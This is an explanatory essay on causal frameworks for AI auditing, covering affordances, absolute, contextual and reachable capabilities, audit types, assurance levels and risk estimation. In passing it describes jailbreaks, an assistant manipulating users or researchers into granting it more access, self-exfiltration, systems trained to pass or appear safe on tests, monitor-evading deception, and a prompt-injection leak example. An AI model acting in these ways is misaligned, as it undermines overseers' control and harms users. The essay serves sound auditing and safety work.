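# Causal frameworks for AI regulation and auditing, and how access to tools changes an AI system's risk

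## What AI audits examine, and the three kinds of capability

An AI audit examines an AI system, and usually the company that builds it, to find out how much harm the system could do and whether the company's statements about its safety are true. Users, investors, insurers and governments all have an interest in the answer, but many of the facts they would need are inside the companies. One way to organise an audit is to use a causal framework, in which the auditor starts with a harm, works back through the conditions it requires, and checks each of them. Access is one of those conditions. For example, a system with no account to draw on cannot spend money, however clever it is. The same system can therefore be nearly harmless or dangerous, depending on what it can access where it is used.

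This example compares one language model, a neural network trained to continue text, in four settings. In the first, its weights (the numbers learned in training) are stored on a disk, and no computer is running it. In the second, a server runs the same weights, and the model answers people who type into a chat window. In the third, it can also use a browser to search the web and open pages. In the fourth, it can also write and run programs and spend from a payment account.

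The model's weights are the same in every setting, but the possible damage differs a great deal. A file on a disk makes no mistakes. In the chat window, a mistake is a wrong sentence, which a reader may or may not act on. In the fourth setting, the same error can end in a deleted folder or an order for forty laptops. The difference comes from access. This makes "can do" ambiguous, because the model on the disk was able to order laptops in one sense and unable to do anything in another. An auditor who reports what a system "can do" has to say which sense they mean.

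Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues named these senses in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* and based an auditing scheme on them. Apollo Research, the London AI safety organisation where they worked, published the paper on 8 November 2023. It is a conceptual essay with no new experiments. The copy posted on Preprints.org in January 2024 carries a notice that it had not been peer reviewed.

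### Audits, evaluations and compliance

The word "audit" covers several activities, and authors in this field divide them up in slightly different ways. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company reports having used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An assessment consists of either or both. They define an audit as a demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence, examines an organisation's records and technology as well as its claims, and gives outsiders some assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

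A compliance audit is narrower. The auditor checks whether a company or system conforms to a list of rules or accepted practices. Most people probably picture this kind of audit, and Sharkey and colleagues consider it ideal where it is possible. In 2023 they thought it was not possible in many areas, because the science of AI safety was young and the standards to check against were still emerging. They therefore use "auditing" broadly, to include evaluations such as risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities.

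Developers now have more to comply with. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points to California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control over an AI system among the safety incidents developers must report, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as a risk for companies to assess and mitigate. But Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) list meaningful safety standards among the things auditing needs to work, and describe the standards for cooperation between companies and outside assessors as nascent, so the wide sense of "audit" remains the useful one.

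Auditors also have to choose what to examine, and a poor choice can undermine careful work. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part, or a simplified version, and drawing conclusions about the whole. For example, a team may test a model thoroughly without tools, find nothing alarming, and wrongly extend that finding to a product that gives the model tools. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Sharkey and colleagues reach a similarly broad scope by tracing causes, with separate audits for the AI system, security, deployment plans, training design and governance.

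### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained network, meaning its architecture and weights. An AI system is the model together with the prompts, retrieval databases and other settings that shape what it does. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's input. A retrieval database is a store of documents from which the system draws relevant passages. A model with nothing added also counts as a system.

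Sharkey and colleagues make the system the object of an audit because these additions change what it can do. In their example, a developer takes a model with no skill at breaking into computers and puts the manual for a piece of attack software into the system prompt. Language models can learn a task from text in their prompt without any change to their weights (in-context learning), so the system may now be able to carry out attacks that the model alone could not. An earlier audit report may then no longer describe the system accurately. Adding documents about cyber offence to a retrieval database can have the same effect.

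Tools are outside the AI system. A browser, for example, is something the system can act through, while the instructions for using it are part of the system. A typical plug-in supplies both the connection to a tool and the prompt that explains it. For access to be the only difference between the four settings, they must therefore all use the same prompt, which explains every tool whether or not it is available.

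### Risk, and what an arrow in a causal diagram claims

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $10, though a company that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to treat them differently. Access can change both probability and severity. Access to a payment account increases the harm a bad decision can do, up to the amount the account will pay out. Access to a million users instead of a hundred makes harm more likely because there are more occasions for something to go wrong.

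A causal diagram is a drawing of boxes and arrows that shows what depends on what. An arrow from one box to another is a claim that changing the first thing, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. For example, an arrow from "payment account" to "money spent" means that closing the account would stop the spending. Leaving an arrow out is also a claim, that changing the first thing would not directly affect the second.

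This is a stronger claim than saying that two things tend to occur together. If incident records showed more accidents among systems with browsers than among systems without, browsers might be causing the accidents. But companies might also be giving browsers mostly to their most capable models, which would have caused about as much trouble without them. Removing the browsers would help in the first case but do little in the second. Because the records look the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires changing one system's access while holding everything else fixed. The four settings are an imaginary version of that experiment.

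Sharkey and colleagues treat capability and access as independent dimensions, either of which can rise without the other, but they expect some entanglement of this kind. The most capable systems are the most likely targets for theft, and may become better able to copy themselves off the computers that hold them. At high levels of capability, unplanned access could therefore rise too, and a regulator who looked only at the overall pattern would struggle to tell which of the two was causing the harm.

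In their diagram, a system's behaviour produces its effects on the world. That behaviour depends on the system's access, capabilities and tendencies, which in turn depend on training, security, decisions about release, and the institutions in which people make such decisions. The diagram is qualitative. It shows where an intervention should make a difference, but estimating the size of that difference requires other evidence.

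### Extreme risks, and the divide between training and deployment

Sharkey and colleagues' paper covers only extreme risks, up to catastrophe, from the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. It excludes smaller, nearer-term harms such as bias, and systems built for one purpose, such as autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that they put safety ahead of cost, political feasibility and the limits of current technology. They present their proposals as options for regulators, though they think all of them could and should be implemented.

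Brundage and colleagues cover a wider range of risks. Their four categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, which include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. The method of working back from a harm also applies to harms that are not catastrophes. An auditor could trace an unauthorised purchase in the same way as an engineered epidemic, and would probably find it easier, since there are fewer steps and people have seen them happen.

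Sharkey and colleagues mainly criticize earlier frameworks for relying on the division between training and deployment. Those frameworks treat a model as in development until its release and in use afterwards, so they place the serious checks around the release date. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the division matters for risk only because it tracks, imperfectly, how much access a system has.

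How much a system can do during training depends on whether the training is offline or online. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed body of data that developers collected beforehand, and it can only output predictions for the current batch. Its capabilities may be growing fast, but it has hardly any way to use them. In online training, the data come from the system's own actions while it learns. A chatbot that learns from live conversations is already talking to people, and a system that learns by browsing is already on the web. A system in online training is therefore much more like a released product than one in offline training. Sharkey and colleagues give unconstrained use of the internet and root access (complete administrative control) on a supercomputing cluster as examples of excessive access during training.

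Conversely, a released model in an application that only sorts incoming mail has formally passed the dangerous threshold, yet it can do less than many models in training. Internal use makes the line even less clear. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever appearing in a product for outsiders, and that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only. A rule that applied only from public release would miss those systems.

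Sharkey and colleagues keep the old division, and there is a practical reason to do so. Access is a better guide to risk, but it is harder to observe than a release, which has a date and an announcement. Changes in access are frequent and often small, and a company can make them without telling anyone.

### Affordances, behaviours and propensities

"Affordance" is the technical term for what this kind of access provides. The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced it for the opportunities that an environment offers an animal. For example, a bench affords sitting to a person, and a drop of honey affords eating to an ant. What an object affords depends on the animal (an apple affords eating to most humans but not to cats), but it does not change with what the animal wants, so the apple still affords eating to someone who is not hungry.

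Sharkey and colleagues apply the idea to machines, defining a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Examples include a browser, a code interpreter, a robot arm, and the people who read what the system writes. These affordances are outside the system, and people can control them. Stix and colleagues, who keep this 2023 definition, therefore call affordances extrinsic, and they call capabilities and propensities intrinsic. They also distinguish affordances from permissions, which determine how the system is authorised to use its affordances. The payment account in the fourth setting is an affordance, and a rule that a person has to approve every purchase above $50 limits the system's permissions.

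A system's behaviours are its outputs and actions, along with the context in which they occur, such as the kind of prompt that brings them out. Sharkey and colleagues count only behaviours that could be useful to the system or to a user, which excludes the random text an untrained network produces.

A propensity is a tendency to show one behaviour rather than another that the system is also capable of. The paper's example is GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which usually declined politely when a user asked it for harmful or discriminatory material. Users showed that it could still write such material by "jailbreaking" it, or finding prompts that got around the refusals, so it had the capability but little propensity to use it. Auditors have to test for both, and propensity is harder to test for. A single success in any setting demonstrates a capability, but to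 establish a propensity, the tester needs to know what the system does across all of the many possible settings, or at least a representative sample of them.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The word "tried" separates capability from propensity, because a system that refuses has not tried. The 2023 definitions cover only what a system could exhibit and do not require reliability. When one success in a thousand attempts is enough to cause harm, a system can cause that harm without being reliable enough to count as capable under the account cited in 2025.

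### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could obtain them from its current situation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a trained system in cold storage. It cannot act as a chatbot because nobody has loaded it and it cannot load itself. Acting as a chatbot is still one of its absolute capabilities, because it would do so if somebody ran it.

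Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system with the absolute capability to browse the web lacks the contextual capability if it has no internet connection.

Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present position. The example in the paper is arithmetic. GPT-4, as Sharkey and colleagues described it in 2023, might be unable to add two six-digit numbers. With a browser it could find an online calculator and get the sum right, so six-digit addition is among its reachable capabilities and outside its contextual ones. (A newer model may well manage the sum unaided. Any task that a model fails alone and passes with a tool would serve.)

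These definitions nest, and a little notation makes the relation exact. Write *a* for a set of affordances and B(*a*) for all the behaviours that the system could exhibit if it had them. Let *a₀* be the affordances that it has today. Then:

- the contextual capabilities are B(*a₀*);
- the reachable capabilities are everything that appears in B(*a*) for at least one *a* that the system could obtain starting from *a₀*, with *a₀* itself included;
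- the absolute capabilities are everything that appears in B(*a*) for at least one *a* of any kind.

A system's contextual capabilities are therefore all reachable, because it can always keep the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are all included in its absolute capabilities, because the affordances it could obtain are among all possible affordances.

If a company adds a browser, the set *a₀* grows, and so do the contextual capabilities, as long as the new tool does not interfere with the old ones. The reachable capabilities usually grow too. The absolute capabilities do not change, because their definition already covers every possible affordance, including browsers. Training, a new system prompt or a new retrieval database changes B instead, so that the same affordances yield different behaviours. In the laptop example, moving the model from the disk to the payment account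 changed *a₀* but not B.

The table places four behaviours in the four settings. Each cell gives the innermost set that contains the behaviour, so "contextual" implies the other two, and "absolute only" means that the system could not perform the behaviour in that setting. The model cannot add six-digit numbers by itself. The people in the chat window give it nothing, and the browser in the third setting cannot log in or pay.

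| Setting | Hold a conversation | Read a web page | Add two six-digit numbers | Run a program on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, not running | absolute only | absolute only | absolute only | absolute only |
| Chat window | contextual | absolute only | absolute only | absolute only |
| Browser | contextual | contextual | reachable | absolute only |
| Code and a payment account | contextual | contextual | contextual | reachable |

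Six-digit addition can be any of the three kinds of capability, depending on the system's tools. With the browser, the system must first find a calculator. With a code interpreter, it can get the answer by writing one line of code, so the behaviour becomes contextual. Renting a server becomes reachable only in the last row, where the system has money to pay for it.

Some authors would describe the same table in different terms. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agentic systems (those that act through tools over several steps), counts a system's components and design as affordances and uses "capabilities" for actions such as executing code or altering an agent's permissions. In this usage, a model that receives a code interpreter gains a capability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues would say it gains an affordance that makes one of its existing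 absolute capabilities contextual. Two audit reports could therefore contain the same facts about a product but differ on whether its capabilities had grown.

The entries marked "absolute only" are the least reliable, because they depend on assumptions about the system's surroundings as well as the model. If a company offers free server trials through a web form, and the browser can fill in forms, then running a program on a server becomes reachable in the third row as well. The chat window is harder to judge. Sharkey and colleagues describe a very capable system that can interact with the outside world only through a terminal researchers use to talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small, but it might manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet, in which case its reachable capabilities are dangerously large. To fill in the chat window row accurately, an auditor would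 have to know how persuasive the system is and also how careful its users are, which is not a property of the system.

The stored model has no reachable capabilities, because a file on a disk cannot obtain anything. But its absolute capabilities are as large as in the other three settings, and a thief who copies the file can choose what to connect it to.

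## The causes of harm in order, and the audit for each

A thief who has copied a model still needs a computer that can run it and something to connect it to before it can do harm. Before the theft, a company had to train a model worth stealing and keep it somewhere a thief could reach. Sharkey and colleagues work back from harm through conditions like these, and name nine determinants of a system's behaviour and five kinds of audit to examine them.

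Behaviour comes first because it is closest to the harm. After an accident, an auditor wants to know which action did the damage, which can be hard to establish when a system has taken thousands of actions through several tools. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives five conditions for a defensible verdict on such an action. If an agent has ordered forty unwanted laptops, for example, the auditor must be able to recover the order from the records, recover the circumstances in which the agent placed it, check the order against a stated policy, and trace responsibility to a component, such as the model or the payment tool. The records must also be protected from tampering, because otherwise the people responsible could have edited them.

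An audit of past behaviour cannot prevent the harm it examines, though it may prevent later harm. To act earlier, auditors have to look at what causes the behaviour.

### The nine determinants

The table follows Sharkey and colleagues' order. They do not grade how much assurance each inspection gives, so the last column is an inference from their remarks on what the methods can show.

| Determinant | What it acts on | What an auditor can inspect | What assurance that gives |
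|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Which capabilities the system can use now or reach | Tools, connections, number of users, guardrails | Good for planned access; weak for access that thieves or users add |
| Absolute capabilities and propensities | Behaviour, within the limits of access | Tests that try to bring out dangerous behaviour | Can prove that a dangerous capability is present, but not that it is absent |
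| Mechanistic structure | Capabilities and propensities | The algorithms inside the network | Could in principle show absence; methods were too weak in 2023 |
| Learning | Mechanistic structure | Training and fine-tuning runs, prompts, retrieval databases | Shows when new skills appear, and whether the system can pick them up from text |
| Effective compute and training data | Learning | Computing power used; contents of the training data | An early warning, with no date for any particular capability |
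| Security | Affordances, through theft, leaks or escape | Physical and digital defences, staff access, response plans | Reveals the weaknesses that the auditors find; attackers may find others |
| Deployment design | Affordances | Plans for who gets which functions, and when | Holds as long as the company keeps to the plan |
| Training-experiment design | Compute, data, learning, and access during training | Plans for scale, data, algorithms and safety checks | Can stop a dangerous system before it exists, but rests on forecasts |
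| Governance and institutions | Decisions about training, release and security | Roles, incentives, records of decisions | Indirect: shows whether good decisions are likely |

The determinants follow two routes from governance to behaviour. One goes through the design of training, then compute and data, learning, the structure of the network and its capabilities. The other goes through security and release decisions, then access. Training design belongs to both, because the people who plan a training run also decide what the system can access while it learns.

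"Mechanistic structure" means the algorithms that a network has learned, which interpretability research tries to read. If researchers could establish that a network contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it would fail to explain how to make a biological weapon, whatever the prompt. Sharkey and colleagues use this example to show what interpretability would add to testing. But the prediction would hold only as long as the system could not look the knowledge up, so auditors would need a list of the system's affordances even if interpretability were perfect.

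Effective compute is the amount of computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency with which the training uses it. If a company finds an algorithm that is twice as efficient, effective compute doubles with no new hardware, so a fixed legal limit on raw computing power permits more capable systems every time algorithms improve. The size of a training run can also be a poor guide to the capability it adds. Sharkey and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a language model's performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the computing power used in its original training. They therefore want the depth of an audit to depend on how much capability a round of training may add, and they want auditors to assess a slightly smaller system before a developer builds the larger one.

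Removing dangerous material from the training data makes a dangerous capability harder for a model to acquire, but does not rule it out. A model that has never seen instructions for making a dangerous chemical might still work them out from its knowledge of similar, safe compounds. An auditor who has checked the data therefore still has to test the model.

A system's history, such as its training data or the minutes of a safety committee, is evidence about what it will do because nobody can measure its capabilities and propensities exactly. If behaviour depends only on affordances, capabilities and propensities, an auditor who knew all three exactly would learn nothing more about behaviour from the history: P(behaviour | affordances, capabilities, propensities, history) would equal P(behaviour | affordances, capabilities, propensities). *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim,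 Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which the history is essential, where an attacker tampers with training data in a way that leaves no perceptible sign in the finished model. The paper compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process because they cannot judge safety from the final product.

### The five audits

System evaluations examine the system itself, including its behaviour, its capabilities and propensities, its internal structure and what it can learn from a prompt. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, they are meant to reduce harm mainly by catching a dangerous system before anyone gives it the access to do damage. Good evaluations could also help research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, by letting developers see a method fail in the laboratory and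 try again. Without them, a developer might discover the failure only when a released system caused an accident.

Training design audits review plans for data, computing power and experiments to prevent dangerous systems from being built. Governance audits examine the organisations that build, regulate or audit AI systems to find out whether people there have the information and incentives to make good decisions.

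A deployment audit covers the access that a company means to give. Apollo Research divides this into the kinds of access (using a model, fine-tuning it or holding its weights), the people and countries that will get it, and the tools the system will have. A security audit covers unintended access, whether through a leak, a break-in or a system that copies itself out of the company's control.

Release decisions and security are worth auditing separately because the same access can have different causes. Suppose a model's weights appear on a public website. If the company put them there, the fault lies in its decision, and an auditor should examine the risk assessment behind it. If a contractor leaked them, the company's release plan may have been sound, and the auditor should find out why a contractor could copy the files. A better release plan would have prevented only the first case. The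 two audits also require different skills. Apollo Research suggests that cybersecurity firms, or even intelligence agencies, may be the best people to do security audits.

Some access is neither planned by the developer nor gained through a break-in, because users give it to the model on purpose. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, scaffolding that used multiple instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal auditors had foreseen or tested for this use, and even OpenAI's evaluations, which included continuous monitoring, had not revealed the possibility for GPT-3.5.

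Sharkey and colleagues divide this problem among several audits. System evaluations would test the scaffolding that users might build, and deployment audits would check the guardrails around the product. This division is reasonable, but it works only if somebody thinks of the scaffolding first. The audits also need to specify whose intentions count, since what a user does on purpose may be an accident from the company's point of view. For example, a deployment audit that covered only the company's own plans would have missed AutoGPT.

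### A theft traced through the chain

A hypothetical case shows how the determinants are related. A criminal group steals a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The harmful behaviour is writing and running attack code.

The model's affordances were the group's own servers, a code interpreter and an internet connection. The developer's filters, usage limits and monitoring were absent because they were never part of the stolen file. The model's ability to write attack code was an absolute capability before the theft, and the thieves' equipment made it a contextual one. The thieves could have used further fine-tuning to weaken any propensity to refuse, and could have tried to teach the model new skills by putting an attack manual in the prompt.

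Earlier in the causal chain, the model's structure came from training on data that included material on cybersecurity. Sharkey and colleagues suggest removing such material to make it harder for a system to break out of the computers that hold it, and doing so might also have made this model less useful to thieves. The thieves also benefited from the large amount of computing power the company had used for training. Whoever designed the training run had decided to build a model with these skills before the company could protect it.

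The deployment may have been very well designed. Customers had to log in, the company limited how much they could use the model, and staff watched for abuse. But the weights were in a poorly protected internal store. Brundage and colleagues call this combination a "boundary mismatch" and warn that an audit of the public product can seriously underestimate the risk behind it. They report that at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen. A governance audit of the invented company might have found that nobody was responsible for the internal store, or that a manager had postponed the repairs to meet a release date.

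Each of the five audits could have found a problem here, but evaluators who honestly tested the public product could still have judged the system safe. The audits therefore depend on one another. If the weights are secure, evaluators can concentrate on what the system does with its planned access and what it could reach from there. If the weights could be stolen, evaluators need to know what the model can do without safeguards and with any tools a thief might choose, which is close to its absolute capabilities. The results of the security audit should therefore help determine what evaluators test. Sharkey and colleagues also want the company to track and secure every copy of a highly capable model, because protecting society after a system has spread widely would be exceptionally difficult, if possible at all.

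### Difficulties with the definitions

The hospital case relied on access and capability being easy to tell apart. They are harder to separate in a plug-in, because its interface is an affordance while its instructions are part of the system. Suppose an agent completes 10 out of 100 tasks with neither, 10 with the instructions alone, 15 with the interface alone and 60 with both. The plug-in adds 50 tasks, of which the interface alone accounts for five and the instructions alone for none. The other 45 come from the combination, and there is no principled way to credit them to access or to capability.

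An auditor doesn't need to settle whether the new skill counts as access or capability. Running all four conditions measures the size of the combined effect, and Sharkey and colleagues require a new audit when either one changes.

Text is a harder case. Sharkey and colleagues treat a cyberattack manual in a retrieval database as part of the system, so they say that adding it can change the system's absolute capabilities. But a system with a browser could learn the same skill from a web page, and absolute capabilities already include what a system could do with any affordance, including that browser and page. On this reading, the system's absolute capabilities included the skill before the manual was added, so the database didn't change them. The best solution is probably for the auditor to list everything the developer loads into the system before the audit, count anything else the system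 has to fetch as access, and use the same list when comparing results.

Another problem with absolute capability is that nobody can observe it. To show that a system lacks a capability, a tester would have to try every possible prompt and affordance. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) notes that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Earlier tests had not brought out this capability.

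Taken literally, the definition may also be too broad. Affordances can include other AI systems and people, so a weak model with access to a team of expert chemists would have an absolute capability for expert chemistry. Stix and colleagues say that a system's capabilities have a limit, and that access partly determines how close the system can get to it. That limit means little unless somebody specifies which kinds of help count.

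Auditors do best to treat absolute capability as an upper limit, estimated for a named list of tools and a stated amount of effort. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to estimate a rough upper bound on what prompting alone can achieve. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites a definition of capability as reliable success if the system "tried". This gives testers a clearer target, but when a system fails, they have to establish that it was trying. In either case, the auditor should report the search along with the result. For example, others can check the claim "We found no working attack code in three weeks, using these tools", but not the broader claim that the system cannot write attack code.

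Sharkey and colleagues call capability and access orthogonal, but also expect them to rise together in the most capable systems. Both claims can hold if "orthogonal" describes how the two are defined, since changing a system's access doesn't change its absolute capabilities. They can still be correlated in existing systems, because a system's access depends on how companies, or people who steal it, choose to use it.

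The correlation between capability and access still matters for policy. If the most capable systems also had the most access, a regulator who estimated average capability and average access separately, then combined them, would underestimate the danger. The word "orthogonal" may encourage that mistake. "Separately adjustable" would be safer, though it too would be inaccurate for a system that could adjust its own access.

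Such a system creates a loop in which its access affects its behaviour, which then affects its access. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers consider, for any affordance, whether an advanced future system could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more. Suppose a chat assistant persuades a user on Monday to install a browser for it. On Tuesday it uses the browser to sign up for a free trial of a rented server, and by Wednesday it is running programs there. An audit that correctly listed the assistant's contextual capabilities on Monday would be out of date by Wednesday.

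Adding time to the diagram removes the loop. Let *aₜ* be the system's access at time *t*, and let Bₜ(*aₜ*) be the behaviours it could exhibit with that access. Its actual behaviour at time *t* is one of these. Its access at the next moment, *aₜ₊₁*, depends on *aₜ*, on what the system just did, and on what people decided in response. If the system also learns as it works, B changes from one moment to the next as well. Every arrow now points forward in time, and an auditor can ask where to cut the chain, for example by requiring a person's approval before the system gets a new tool. (A persuasive system may of course influence that person too.)

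The definition of reachable capabilities already covers this process, since it includes whatever the system could do with access it could eventually obtain. But the definition sets no time limit. To list what the assistant could reach, the auditor has to predict the choices of many people over many steps, and the predictions get worse as the period grows. A usable audit would state the period it covers, such as the next thirty days, and its assumptions about people.

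### From evaluating models to auditing companies

In 2023, two other groups proposed ways to connect tests to decisions. Shevlane and colleagues, who came from AI companies, universities and research institutes, proposed evaluating whether a model has capabilities that could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it has the propensity to use them. Developers would use the results in risk assessments that inform decisions about training, release and security, and would also report the results to outsiders. As a rule of thumb, the group would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities were sufficient to cause such harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

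Sharkey and colleagues fault this framework, among others, for relying on the distinction between training and deployment, but the criticism is only partly fair. Shevlane and colleagues described deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the world. But they also wanted developers to evaluate an expansion of a model's tools before launching it, test models with and without such additions, and consider evaluating systems meant for internal use. They treated a new tool as one kind of update to a model, whereas Sharkey and colleagues treated access as a separate variable.

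Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, divided auditing into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops a model, model audits examine the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, and application audits examine the products built on it. Each layer supplies information to the others. For example, a model audit records the model's limitations, and an application audit checks whether a product's designers took them into account. Records of the product's effects then go back to the developer. Sharkey and colleagues took the tasks of their governance audit from this scheme: reviewing how the organisation runs, keeping a record of development, and mapping who is responsible for what.

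In the three-layer scheme, a model would get many of its tools at the application layer, when somebody builds it into a product. Mökander and colleagues wanted continuous monitoring there, but they argued that governance and model audits should be obligatory and application audits more selective. If access matters as much as Sharkey and colleagues think, this leaves a gap, because a model found harmless in its audit could then be built into a product that gives it far more access.

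Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal treats the whole company, including its computing hardware, as the main object of an audit. The hardware matters partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be running a system the auditors don't know about.

Besides boundary mismatch, they describe three other ways to commit an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer applies to the product. Or components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps carry out the same tasks as part of an agent with many tools. The last two are largely problems of access, and an auditor who followed Sharkey and colleagues' framework would look for them. The riskier internal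 model is easier to miss with a framework that starts from one system, because the auditor has to know that the other model exists.

Brundage and colleagues also grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on how long the auditors work, how much they can see, and how much they must take on trust. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on significant investment beginning soon.

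| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
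| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
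| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the weakness in the hospital case, because it focuses on one system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. An AAL-2 audit can detect basic security failures, but only in the areas the auditors examine.

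Auditing practice was well behind this at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Assessments were one-off and focused on what models could do and, increasingly, what they tended to do. Few examined safety culture or the controls around a product. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, among the first audits to reach AAL-1. It covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Evaluators had put most of their effort into one of the causal framework's nine determinants.

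An auditor could use the causal framework to decide what to check and the assurance levels to show how far to trust the findings. Brundage and colleagues assign one level to a whole audit, but the evidence behind it may be uneven. An auditor might know a great deal about a model's capabilities and very little about who can copy its weights. Stating the strength of the evidence for each determinant would show readers where it is weak.

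### What has to follow from an audit

An audit reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Apollo Research pointed out that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations to companies, and wanted regulators to be able to stop a deployment on an auditor's evidence. Sharkey and colleagues go further and say that evaluations without enforceable plans for bad results may not be worth doing, since some of them carry risks of their own. For example, a system prompted to copy itself during a test might do so.

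Apollo Research had planned to work as an external auditor, so it had an interest in the case for auditing, but it is fairly open about the weaknesses. It warns that companies may use audits to cover for poor safety work, or as a reason to do less of that work themselves. Developers may also train their systems to pass the tests, and even if they do not, the tests select for systems that pass. Suppose companies submit 100 systems, ten of which are dangerous, and the tests catch eight of the ten without any false alarms. The two that get through are likely to be the ones best at appearing safe. Keeping some tests secret and using them rarely would reduce this problem but not remove it.

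Auditing a finished model also assumes that the system cannot escape during training. If it can, the audit protects nobody, which is another reason to examine training plans beforehand. Auditing is also much easier when only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful systems. If anyone could train or substantially modify one, Apollo Research thinks auditing would be much harder, though still possible, and would need very strong regulatory backing.

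An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because there are only a few leading AI companies and losing one as a customer would take away much of its income. Apollo Research compares this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and proposes that regulators choose the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard, and want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

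## Estimating how a change of access changes risk

An auditor who has traced the causes of a possible leak knows where to look for weaknesses. A company deciding whether to give its assistant an email account also needs to know how much risk the account would add. To estimate risk from a causal diagram, an analyst lists the pathways from the system to the harm, estimates how many times a year each would cause the harm, and multiplies that number by the damage done each time.

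With *a* for the set of affordances that the system has, the expected harm per year is:

H(*a*) = Σₖ Nₖ(*a*) × Pₖ(*a*) × Sₖ(*a*)

The sum is over pathways, indexed by *k*. Nₖ(*a*) is the number of opportunities per year for pathway *k* to begin, Pₖ(*a*) is the probability that an opportunity ends in harm, and Sₖ(*a*) is the average severity of that harm. The analyst calculates Pₖ(*a*) by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in the pathway, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The effect of a new tool is H with the tool minus H without it, with the model, prompts and workplace held fixed.

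A new tool can change any of these terms. If an assistant that used to read only its users' files gets access to incoming mail, N rises, because strangers can now send it documents. If it can open the whole customer database instead of one customer's record, the same mistake exposes more people, so S rises. A tool for checking a sender's identity could make one of the steps less likely, in which case more access would reduce risk. A tool can also add a new pathway to the sum, which is the easiest change to overlook because every term in the old estimate stays the same.

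Access to a tool changes risk partly by changing how much people use the AI system. If a tool makes an assistant more useful and staff give the assistant twice as many tasks, the expected yearly harm doubles even if the risk of each task stays the same. A company that reports only the risk per task would miss this increase.

### A worked example: leaks from an office assistant

The figures in this example are invented. An office assistant does 10,000 tasks a year and reads one document for each. In one document in a hundred, an attacker has planted instructions to send private data to an outside address. The assistant follows 5% of these instructions, and a filter misses 20% of its attempts to send the data. Each year, the assistant therefore reads 100 documents with planted instructions, tries to send private data five times and gets past the filter once.

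If the assistant has access to private data and can send messages out, the company should expect one leak a year. Removing either kind of access would prevent these leaks, because a leak requires both. If the assistant keeps both, human confirmation that stops 90% of the remaining attempts would reduce the expected number to 0.1 a year.

| Access | Expected leaks per year |
|---|---|
| Neither private data nor outgoing messages | 0 |
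| Private data only | 0 |
| Outgoing messages only | 0 |
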